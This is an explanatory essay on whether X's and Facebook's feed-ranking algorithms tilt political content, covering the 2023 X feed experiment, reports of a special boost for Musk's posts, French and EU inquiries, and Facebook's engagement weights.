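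### The feed under Musk in 2023

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. The researchers recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each person to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it. The 4,965 people who completed the final survey spent an average of just over seven weeks in the study. Before it began, 76% of participants had been using the ranked feed, which is X's default, and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching ranking on and switching it off separately.

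To find out what the ranking favoured, the researchers asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. At the start 784 people ran it, and at the end 599 did. A language model, Llama 3, labelled the posts as liberal or conservative and sorted them by type of author, and the researchers checked its labels against human judgements. The table shows how users' ranked feeds differed from their chronological feeds.

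| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Change in ranked feed, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | +2.9 |
| Liberal | 32.0% | +1.0 |
| Political activists, all | 21.5% | +5.9 |
| Conservative activists | 8.4% | +2.8 |
| Liberal activists | 12.9% | +3.1 |
| News organisations, all | 26.7% | −15.5 |
| Conservative news | 3.2% | −1.8 |
| Liberal news | 8.5% | −4.8 |
| Entertainment | 42.4% | +9.1 |

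Gauthier and colleagues found a tilt to the right because the ranked feeds contained a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feeds. Among Democrats, conservative posts rose from 5.4% of political content in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the ranked one, and among Republicans and independents from 52.4% to 54.2%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one in the ranked feed, which is less surprising given that 46% of participants were Democrats and 21% Republicans. A conservative who complains that X is full of liberals could therefore be right even if its ranking favours conservatives.

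Part of the tilt may come from how the ranking treated news. It cut both liberal and conservative news by about 56%. But liberal news had taken up much more of the chronological feed, so the cut removed 4.8 points of liberal content and only 1.8 points of conservative content. That 3.0-point difference is larger than the 1.9-point gap between the overall gains of conservative and liberal posts. A ranking that demoted all news equally, regardless of party, could therefore produce a tilt of this size.

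The demotion of news only partly explains why conservative posts gained more. Excluding news, and assuming the categories overlap as their names suggest, conservative posts still grew by about 41% and liberal posts by about 25%. Activists on both sides gained, but conservative activists gained more relative to their starting share.

### Why switching the ranking off changed nothing

Seven weeks on the ranked feed moved several opinions to the right among users whom the researchers had switched from the chronological feed. These users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The 95% confidence interval for policy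 priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, so the true effect could be quite small. But an index combining all the questions on policy and current events also moved to the right, by 0.12 standard deviations, so the shift is less likely to be a fluke on a single question.

Participants did not change party, and their feelings towards the two parties did not grow further apart. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

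People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in any of these attitudes. This half of the experiment had 3,759 participants and the other had 1,206, so a small sample does not explain the lack of change.

Gauthier and colleagues think that the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. The ranked feed shows users accounts they don't follow, and some users start following them. Those accounts' posts then appear in the chronological feed too, so switching the ranking off doesn't remove them. Among participants who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those switched to ranking followed at least one conservative account afterwards, against 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The experiment had no significant effect on whether people followed liberal accounts. Conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological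 feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had spent the seven weeks on ranking than for people who had never switched, an increase of 60%.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the shift in opinions. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 people who had started on the chronological feed, so the difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. People who had chosen the chronological feed also had to find the setting, and may differ from other users in ways that affect how they respond. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, but they acknowledge that this could not rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

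The explanation also bears on an earlier null result from Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to move users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. They reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) that the change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The experiment only tested switching the ranking off, which did not change the minds of X's users either. It therefore can't rule out that ranking had influenced people years earlier, when they first encountered it, although people often cite it as evidence that feed ranking doesn't change minds. It also provides no evidence that ranking had influenced them, and Facebook may differ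 from X.

Gauthier and colleagues warn against generalising from a study of one platform over one summer. X could have changed its ranking during the study without telling anyone. The participants were active users, so people who rarely open X would probably be less affected. Compliance was mostly self-reported, and about 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

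### Comparing 2020 with 2023

The two studies can't show whether the tilt grew under Musk, because they measured different things. The 176% amplification of British Conservatives is the increase in how many people saw at least one tweet from the party's legislators. The 2.9-point rise in conservative content is the increase in the share of the first 100 posts that leaned right, whoever wrote them. Ranking could double the reach of a party's legislators and hardly change the share of conservative posts, since politicians write only a small part of what anyone reads.

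The comparisons also treat followed accounts differently. Twitter compared two groups of users who had spent years on different feeds, so its results could include changes in whom people followed. The browser extension study compared two feeds for the same person, so the followed accounts were the same in both. If ranking had already led someone to follow conservative activists, those activists' posts would also appear in the person's chronological feed, and the comparison would miss that part of the effect.

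Even the seemingly conflicting results on news may be compatible. In 2020, ranking amplified tweets that linked to articles from most groups of outlets, whereas in 2023 it demoted posts by news organisations. The first study counted links shared by anyone, while the second counted posts from the organisations' own accounts. An article can spread widely when readers argue over it, even if few people see the newspaper's own post.

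Both studies found a tilt to the right. Twitter found it under a management that conservatives accused of favouring the left, and Gauthier and colleagues found it under Musk, about a year before he endorsed Trump. The simplest reading is that a ranking system can tilt right even if the people who built it are not right-wing. But the later tilt could have had a different cause from the earlier one, because the ranking, the users and the news all changed between the two studies.

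### The Media Research Center's contrary claim

The Media Research Center, the conservative group that publishes NewsBusters, reached the opposite conclusion. In August 2025 Schneider accused X of boosting Democrats in Congress and holding back Republicans. The following month, the group published a similar study of news outlets that set out its method in full (Media Research Center, 2025).

The Center wrote a script that asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to score every outlet in the AllSides ratings from 0 to 100 on four metrics: mass appeal (how diverse an account's followers are), reputation, toxicity and how well the account retains followers. It ran the script three times in September and averaged the results. To combine the four scores into a "visibility score", it used weights from July, when it had asked Grok five times how much each metric counts and averaged the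 answers. Left-leaning outlets averaged 83 and right-leaning ones 72. *The New York Times* came first with 91, and no right-leaning outlet made the top 25.

The sums can be checked approximately. In a page on its 2024 scores for politicians, Media Research Center's *Sen. J.D. Vance*, the group gave Grok's weights as 38% for mass appeal, 30% for reputation, 21% for toxicity and 11% for followers. Applied to the 2025 averages, with toxicity subtracted from 100 because a high score is bad, they give almost exactly the published results:

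Left: 0.38 × 83 + 0.30 × 82 + 0.21 × 85 + 0.11 × 82 = 83.0

Right: 0.38 × 74 + 0.30 × 69 + 0.21 × 71 + 0.11 × 71 = 71.5

The arithmetic is consistent, but every number came from Grok, a chatbot. The Center did not measure how many people saw any outlet's posts. Nothing in its method shows that Grok could look up the scores X's software gave these accounts, and a chatbot will usually give a number between 0 and 100 when asked for one. Six right-leaning outlets, including *The Epoch Times* and *The Blaze*, all received exactly 60 for reputation, which looks more like a guess than a calculation.

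In the second half of the same study, the Center asked Grok several political questions, such as whether Trump is a good president, and concluded that the chatbot relies heavily on left-leaning sources and always sides with the left. If that is true, Grok's rating of conservative outlets as toxic and poorly regarded may reflect the chatbot's own bias rather than X's ranking. The Center also reported that the share of right-leaning outlets with a reputation score below 65, its threshold for suppression, fell from 75% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. It concluded that censorship had declined, but a change in the chatbot could have caused the same drop.

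Part of the complaint has a firmer basis, because Twitter did have an account-reputation score called Tweepcred. Musk promised in 2023 to delete it. When critics said in 2025 that X was still using such metrics, he replied that the code was "just a snapshot of the current situation" and that a Grok-based system would replace it. It would therefore have been reasonable to ask X for the scores and test whether they differed by party.

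The Center's own site had urged caution about this kind of evidence four years earlier. When Twitter released its study, NewsBusters' *Internal Twitter Study Says Platform ‘Amplifies’ The Right* (2021) objected that the results showed amplification but not its cause, and quoted Chowdhury as saying that the company was "not entirely sure why it is happening". The objection was fair, and it applies with more force to the claims of 2025, since Twitter had at least recorded which tweets appeared on people's screens.

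### Causes that need no political aim

A week after Twitter published its findings, NYU’s Center for Social Media and Politics, in *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (2021), proposed that conservatives gained reach because they drew more hostile replies. On Twitter, a post with many more replies and quotes than plain retweets has usually annoyed people. The researchers scored tweets by members of Congress as follows:

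Ratio = (replies + quotes − retweets) ÷ (replies + quotes + retweets)

A tweet with 70 replies and quotes and 30 retweets scores 0.4, while one with 30 replies and quotes and 70 retweets scores −0.4. The two members of Congress with the highest typical scores in 2021 were Kyrsten Sinema and Joe Manchin, Democratic senators who had blocked much of their own party's programme. The next 18 were all Republicans. If the ranking rewarded replies regardless of tone, people who replied to mock a Republican's tweet were helping to spread it.

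The NYU researchers did not claim to have shown that Twitter's software responded to this signal, and their data covered only the United States and began after the period that Twitter studied. Later comments by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, make the mechanism more believable. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) quotes him as saying that the model's prediction of replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said X had since changed how it used those predictions. His remark concerns angry content in general, so it does not show which party the mechanism helped in 2020 or 2023.

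The supply of posts is another possible cause. Harwell and Merrill, in *On Elon Musk's X, Republicans Go Viral as Democrats Disappear*, a 2024 *Washington Post* analysis of 100 prolific congressional accounts, found that Republicans were posting more, gaining more followers and going viral more often. Quorum's *2025 Congress on X* (2025), based on 618,545 posts, reported that Republicans had overtaken Democrats on the platform in 2024 and widened their lead in 2025. More Republican posts would make X look more Republican, but they would also fill the chronological feed, so they would not automatically increase amplification.

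The measured tilt might even have come from Democrats posting more often than Republicans. If Republicans only began posting more than Democrats in 2024, Democrats presumably posted more in 2023, and perhaps in 2020. A ranked feed that reduced the advantage of frequent posting would then have seemed to amplify Republicans. Researchers could test this by comparing politicians who post equally often.

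Something similar probably happened to news organisations. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), which also compared Twitter's ranked and chronological feeds, found that news outlets lost the most from ranking, and suggests that this is because they post more often than ordinary accounts. Musk's account was the most amplified. He denied an allegation that it had been boosted, but a boost for one account would be separate from a tilt between parties.

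*Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), an audit that examined responses to posts by Alice Weidel, leader of the far-right AfD, warns that bots may generate some of the engagement that makes posts popular. It also cites research in which misleading posts and conspiracy theories attracted more views and reactions, often because they sound sensational and novel. A party that posts more of this material could gain reach even if the ranking treats all parties alike.

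### How to tell these causes from a deliberate one

X could settle much of this with its own records. Staff could take conservative and liberal posts that the model predicts will draw equal numbers of likes and replies, from accounts that post equally often and are equally popular, and compare how high the software ranks them. If the posts rank equally, the tilt comes from users' behaviour and the general formula combined. If the conservative posts rank higher, some other part of the system is raising them, and staff could switch off components one by one to find it.

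Outsiders can do only some of this. One example is an audit of TikTok led by Talal Rahwan and Yasir Zaki of New York University Abu Dhabi, published in *Nature* in May 2026. According to *TikTok při prezidentských volbách v USA stranil republikánům, ukázala analýza* (2026), by the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, the team created 323 artificial accounts in three US states, trained them to watch Democratic, Republican or neutral videos, and recorded TikTok's recommendations for 27 weeks before the 2024 election. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and much of it attacked Democrats.

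TikTok's imbalance remained after the researchers adjusted for engagement, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Election Was Rigged'*, which makes popularity a less likely explanation. Despite its headline, the article says the findings do not prove the election was rigged. The researchers could not determine whether the tilt came from TikTok's recommendation rules, the supply of videos or something else about the platform. TikTok objected, in a statement reported by Truthout, that fake accounts do not reflect how people use the service. The objection has some merit, since real users search, skip and follow in ways that a script may not. Even so, a rightward tilt on a platform Musk did not own is another reason not to assume that his politics explain the one on X.

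Timing can also help distinguish a change in ranking from a change in user behavior. A sudden tilt while users behave as before suggests a ranking change more strongly than one that grows slowly as one party's supporters become more active. Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media scholars, reported that conservative accounts on X gained visibility relative to progressive ones from July 2024, the month Musk endorsed Trump. Trump also survived an assassination attempt that month and Joe Biden left the race, so users had their own reasons to behave differently. The researchers said that without access to X's systems, it was impossible to know whether the company had changed its ranking.

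Even if a matched comparison inside X showed that the whole tilt was due to replies, someone could have kept the reply weight high because it helped one party. Only evidence of why people chose that weight could show whether this happened.

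## Elon Musk's posts on X and the evidence of deliberate boosting

In February 2023, journalists reported that Twitter's engineers had written a special ranking rule for Elon Musk, the company's owner. A ranking system can learn a political tilt that nobody chose, but a rule for one account has to be deliberate because somebody must enter the account's name.

### The report of a thousandfold boost

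On Sunday 12 February, Musk and President Joe Biden both posted support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's post drew nearly 29 million views, and Musk's drew a little over 9.1 million before he deleted it. According to *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, Musk flew to California that night to demand an explanation from his staff. At 2:36 on Monday morning, his cousin James sent engineers an urgent request for help, and about 80 people eventually worked on the problem. Musk's deputies had warned the team that they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix it.

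Platformer reported that by Monday afternoon engineers had deployed code that let Musk's posts skip the usual quality filters and multiplied their scores by 1,000. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", although it applied only to him. The code also exempted him from the rule that stops one account from flooding the feed. The multiplier was still running, at a lower value, when the article appeared on Tuesday.

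Multiplying a post's score by 1,000 makes the model's predictions almost irrelevant. In the invented example with a reply weight of 1, the local news item scored 0.11. A post that a user has a 0.1% chance of liking and no chance of replying to would score 0.001, and the user would probably never see it. The factor of 1,000 raises its score to 1, well above the local news, even though the model correctly predicted that the user doesn't care about the post.

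Platformer relied on unnamed people familiar with the events and on documents it did not publish in the article. Musk called the story "bogus". *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he blamed an employee who had been on paid leave for months and had already accepted a job at Google, and that he threatened legal action. The reporters, Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, replied that his accusation was "completely false" and stood by their story. Musk also said that his likes and views over six months, relative to his follower count, showed no unusual boost, but he admitted that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts.

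Some of the work that weekend may have fixed a real fault. Platformer also reported internal estimates that Musk's posts were appearing only about half as often as some engineers expected. Musk said on the day of the game that an overloaded service had kept up to 95% of his posts out of the feed of followed accounts. But fixing a delivery fault would not require a multiplier for one person.

### What outsiders could measure

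Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli (2024), in *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse*, compared views of Musk's and Biden's posts with their levels in the first week of February. From 13 to 16 February, the running average for Musk rose to four standard deviations above his earlier average, while Biden's showed no such rise. The proportion of viewers who liked Musk's posts did not change systematically, so his posts gained likes because more people saw them. They conclude that unusually engaging content does not explain the spread of Musk's posts.

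This is good evidence of a change in distribution, but it doesn't rule out the bug that Musk described. Replies made up 419 of the 526 items (about 80%) that Gravino and colleagues collected from his account, but only 12 of Biden's 250. A fault that promoted replies would therefore have helped Musk far more than Biden. A better comparison would have been with other popular accounts that replied as often as Musk did.

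*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* provides a second measurement, from 11 to 27 February. The researchers collected the first ten posts in the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 people. Musk's posts appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, a gain of 1,236. The next most amplified account gained 144. Biden's official account gained 89, so ranking raised the visibility of both men in the Super Bowl story. The published totals cover the whole period, so they can't show whether Musk's advantage outlasted the bug.

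In October 2024, Fortune (2024) created 12 test accounts that did not follow Musk or actively engage with his posts. His posts appeared on all 12 within two sessions. This is weaker evidence of a special rule, because X has little information about a new account and might reasonably show it posts from the most popular people on the platform.

### The labels in the 2023 code

Twitter published part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, about six weeks after Platformer's story. Readers soon found a label called "author_is_elon", alongside labels for Democrats, Republicans and "power users". In a public audio session that day, a senior engineering manager, Haofei Wang, said the Musk label was "only for stats tracking purposes". Capelouto (2023), in *Elon Musk’s tweets get their own category in Twitter’s algorithm*, also reported that the company said the party labels were old and helped staff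 check whether Twitter promoted some groups more than others. Musk said he had not known about the label for his posts. He ordered staff to remove the party labels.

A label used for measurement can still affect what people see. Before a company changes its ranking for everyone, it usually tests the change on a random group of users and compares their results with everyone else's. Suppose a new misinformation filter works well but cuts views of Republican accounts by 6% and of Democratic accounts by 2%. If managers reject every change that affects the parties unequally, they will drop the filter, and the party labels will have helped decide which ranking formula the company uses.

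The code sent the counts to Twitter's experiment platform, which it had historically used to decide whether to launch changes. In an article for CSMaP, the political scientist Sol Messing noted that conservative accounts tend to share more misinformation than liberal ones, so requiring changes to affect both parties equally could block safety features. The same requirement could also protect either party from an accidental disadvantage. Messing thought the Musk label was consistent with reports that engineers worried about the owner's experience, and that anyone running a special boost would want such counts. The counts would also be useful to a company that was only afraid of annoying its owner.

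The labels alone show only that Twitter counted Musk's posts separately, not that it added to their scores. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, goes further than the labels alone support when he says that earlier code "directly revealed preferences" for Musk's posts.

The release did include a published multiplier for paying subscribers to Twitter Blue. It could double the scores of their posts for people who did not follow them and quadruple the scores for people who did. A hand-written multiplier for Musk would therefore be technically unremarkable, although a secret boost for the owner is quite different from a published benefit that anyone can buy.

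### The break in July 2024

The later evidence comes from a period when Musk was campaigning. On 13 July 2024, a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed Trump shortly afterwards. Graham and Andrejevic collected engagement figures for Musk and other prominent political accounts from 1 January to 25 October and found a sudden rise in engagement at that point. The last column below divides Musk's growth factor by that of the other accounts. For views, this is 2.38 ÷ 1.57, which means Musk's growth factor was 52% higher.

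| Measure | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

To find the break, the researchers used a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It starts from an average and keeps a running total of how far each new value departs from it:

New total = old total + (today's value − average)

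Suppose an account averages 10 million views a day, and we keep a running total of each day's difference from that average. After four days of 9, 11, 10 and 10 million views, the total is zero. If the next three days bring 15, 14 and 16 million, it climbs to 5, 9 and 15 million. Random ups and downs tend to cancel out, while a lasting change moves the total steadily in one direction. The estimated date of the break is when the climb begins, but the calculation doesn't show what caused it.

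The researchers then compared the change in Musk's views with the change for the other accounts, a method called difference-in-differences. According to *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024), Musk's posts averaged about 4.43 million more views than the others before the break, and afterwards gained about 6.4 million more than the others did. The 6.4 million figure probably overstates his advantage. If one account averages 5 million views and another 500,000, and both grow by 57%, the larger account gains about 2.6 million more views without any favouritism. Percentage growth is a fairer comparison, and Musk is still well ahead on that measure.

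The date is a harder problem, because Musk endorsed Trump partly in reaction to the attempt on Trump's life, and the two events were so close together that their effects are hard to separate. The shooting made people more interested in politics, and the endorsement made Musk a participant in the campaign. Both could have drawn more likes and replies to his posts, and a ranking system trained on engagement would then have shown them to more people with no change to its code. Comparing him with other accounts removes the effect of these events only if they affected everyone's popularity equally, which is unlikely, since only Musk both owned the platform and had just endorsed Trump.

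The table also allows a rough comparison of July 2024 with February 2023. In February 2023, Musk's views rose while his likes per view stayed about the same. After the July 2024 break, his likes per view rose by a factor of about 1.2, which suggests that viewers had become more enthusiastic. But likes per view rose more on the other accounts, by a factor of about 1.46. Musk's smaller increase might mean that X was pushing his posts to less interested people, or that he was already reaching such people as his audience grew.

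### One account or one party

Graham and Andrejevic also compared five prominent Republican accounts with five Democratic ones, using 56,184 posts. The method placed the break on 14 July. Republican accounts had more views even before that date, and Iyer reports that they gained a further 952,300 afterwards. Reposts did not differ significantly between the parties before or after the break. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence about Musk. Ten accounts can't represent two parties, one or two very popular people can move the average, and X's restrictions on data meant the researchers could not be sure they had every post.

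According to the abstract quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, the shift in engagement suggests "platform-level changes" that affected all the accounts in the study. A major news event could also have affected them all.

Even a boost for Musk alone could help Republicans. He might have made Republican accounts more visible by reposting them, without any rule that favoured their party. His own posts would also add to the conservative share of the feed whenever he wrote as a conservative. One additional such post in every hundred in the feed could account for about a third of the 2.9-point rise in conservative content that Gauthier and colleagues measured in 2023. The reported multiplier would have promoted his opinion of a football team in February 2023 and, if it was still running in the autumn of 2024, his campaign for Trump.

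### The French and European inquiries

French authorities are treating alleged manipulation of X's ranking as a possible crime. The inquiry followed a complaint on 12 January 2025 from Éric Bothorel, a member of parliament for President Macron's party, who was worried about recent changes to the algorithm and apparent interference in how Musk ran the platform. According to Proto Thema's *Γαλλία* (2026), a senior cybersecurity official in the French civil service filed a second complaint, saying that changes to the algorithm had given too much prominence to poor and "particularly problematic" political content. Under the legal theory summarised in Dnews' *Έλον Μασκ*, biased algorithms may have distorted the operation of an automated data-processing system.

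Police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February 2026, and prosecutors summoned Musk for voluntary questioning on 20 April, but he did not appear. On 7 May, the prosecutor put investigating judges in charge and asked them to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*. The case now also covers sexual deepfakes made with Grok and suspected complicity in distributing child pornography, neither of which concerns political ranking. Musk denied the initial accusations in July 2025 and called the inquiry politically motivated. In late August 2026, Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was using a forthcoming book to call for Musk to be placed under formal investigation,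 which suggests that the judges had not yet done so.

The European Commission is applying a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, including risks to elections. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and demanded internal documents about its recommender in January 2025. In January 2026 it extended the case to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommender systems, including its switch to Grok-based ranking. It had not ruled on that question by then. Its €120 million fine of December 2025 concerned blue checkmarks, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X could breach its duty to assess and reduce risks without anyone intending to help a political party, whereas the French complaints allege something closer to tampering.

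### Testimony, code and statistics

Insiders are the best source on motive, because they may have heard the order or read the messages. Platformer reported what Musk wanted, how his deputies pressed the engineers and what the engineers built. But readers have to trust its unnamed sources, some of whom had reason to resent Musk. The figures from Gravino and colleagues make the account considerably more credible because they come from a separate source and match its dates, but Platformer's sources remain the only evidence for the factor of 1,000.

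Code is the best evidence of a hand-written rule, provided that it is the code the company runs. Twitter chose what to publish and when, so code published in March without a multiplier would not have shown that Twitter used none in February. Code is much weaker evidence of learned preferences. Narayanan pointed out for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nobody can work out from the published files why Twitter recommended a particular post, because the files omit the trained models and the data.

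Outside statistics can show that reach changed even when a company publishes nothing. They are almost the only evidence for July 2024, and Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who read the preprint, told Iyer that it was hard to tell an intentional change from "a quirk of a warped algorithm". Graham and Andrejevic argue that because Musk had adjusted the algorithm for himself before, it would be surprising if he were not tilting X towards Trump. The earlier episode makes another boost for his own account more believable, but it is weak evidence that he would boost a party, because the reported motive in 2023 was that Biden's football post had outperformed his.

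## Engagement as a stand-in for what people want

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that friends and relatives would discuss. By April 2019, its researchers were passing on complaints from political parties that the change rewarded attacks on opponents. There is much better evidence of what staff knew at Facebook than at X, because Frances Haugen, a data scientist who left Facebook in May 2021, secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower*. The papers describe an effect the company had not planned and show roughly when staff discovered it.

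### What Facebook set out to reward

Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's main ranked feed, the News Feed, wrote in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018) that the company wanted it to be "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". He explained that the software would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and place those higher. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for people, and said he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook.

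The company had a second, less publicised reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on the leaked documents, reports that likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared users would eventually leave. In an internal training video, an employee gave both reasons: an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and the risk that people would abandon an app that was bad for them.

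Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook arranged the feed to maximize this score and judged the change by the same score.

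Facebook's points system scored friendly conversations and arguments the same way. In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his own company's posts, although he had a commercial interest in the ranking. The post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

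The change succeeded by the company's own measures. Time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests that August. Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users over the same summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse, which suggests that engagement was already diverging from what users wanted.

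### What the parties said they did

Before the European elections of 2019, a Facebook team travelled around the EU to hear from politicians. Its report that April contains the complaint about "far more negative content". One Polish party's social media managers estimated that the new ranking had shifted their posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said that the ranking had led them to adopt more extreme policies.

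These statements come from people with a reason to blame someone else for their own behaviour, and the independent evidence only partly supports them. Dominik Batorski, who founded a Polish analytics firm, examined public posts for a *Washington Post* article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared, which fits the complaint. But Civic Platform, one of Poland's two main parties, seems to have turned negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the main page of its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and he said that much of the hostile campaigning happened elsewhere. His analysis therefore gives stronger support to the claim that Facebook rewarded negative posts than to the claim that the parties responded by writing more of them.

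Not every party minded. The far-right Confederation's head of social media called Facebook's ranking a "hate algorithm" but thought his party was good at emotional messages and attributed about 70% of its success to Facebook. His counterpart at the left-wing Razem said its posts reached few people outside its own circle unless they attacked someone. Publishers also felt they had little choice. *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change*, a Reuters Institute study based on interviews at 12 newspapers and broadcasters in six European countries, found that many organisations were frustrated by Facebook's frequent changes but still concentrated their social media work there.

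When authors adapt like this, the usual way of measuring amplification, which compares the ranked feed with a chronological one, misses part of the effect. Suppose a party doubles the share of its posts that are attacks because the ranking rewards them. Its followers will see more attacks in the chronological feed too, so a researcher will find little difference in negativity between the two feeds, even though the ranking increased it in both.

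### Which fixes Facebook adopted

Facebook's staff proposed several remedies. In April 2019, a data scientist suggested reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. His colleagues later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on or share it. A post could therefore rank highly for someone with no interest in it because strangers might argue about it.

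Tests showed that weakening this component for posts about politics and health, where Facebook's staff had most evidence of harm, reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it to other subjects. According to Hagey and Horwitz, she told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing the idea, but not to launching it at the expense of MSI, the measure that had caused the trouble: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

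The weight of the angry reaction took longer to change. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), published in the *Washington Post*, traces it through the leaked documents. In 2017, Facebook made every emoji reaction worth five likes, reasoning that choosing one took more effort and showed a stronger response. An employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts might invite spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." Zuckerberg once encouraged users to click the angry face on things they disliked, though doing so would have made the software show them more of the same.

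In 2018 Facebook cut the value of every emoji reaction to four likes. The following year its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the value of several reactions, including "angry", "wow" and "haha", to one like or zero, but at the last minute the company declined to treat emotions differently. Some employees had argued that anger is a basic human emotion, and that posts that provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. In 2020 Facebook reduced the value of all reactions to one and a half likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

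Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. The company's own data scientists, who had every reason to look for a drop, found this result. It suggests that, for this weight at least, Facebook did not have to trade engagement for safety and could have made the change earlier with little loss.

The angry face's contribution to the wider problem is less clear. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the *Post* had overstated the role of anger, since all five new emoji had the same weight. The *Post*'s own figures partly support the objection. People clicked the angry face 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry clicks would be worth about 2.1 billion points, only 3% as much as the likes, while "love" would be worth 55 billion.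 Anger could still have mattered a great deal for political posts if the angry clicks were concentrated there. But comments were worth up to six times as much as any emoji, and the company did not set their weight to zero.

Facebook also tried to demote posts that its software judged harmful, usually by halving their scores. An average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that some posts reached a billion. Even after its score was halved, such a post still ranked above everything else in the feed. A safety rule can be in the code and have almost no effect, so published code or a company's list of precautions does not show how well those precautions work.

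### When an unplanned effect became a known one

Nobody at Facebook seems to have wanted angrier politics. Haugen, the company's best-known critic, told CBS News that nobody there was malevolent and that Zuckerberg "has never set out to make a hateful platform". James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said the company had hoped to bring people together and did not understand how the change might backfire.

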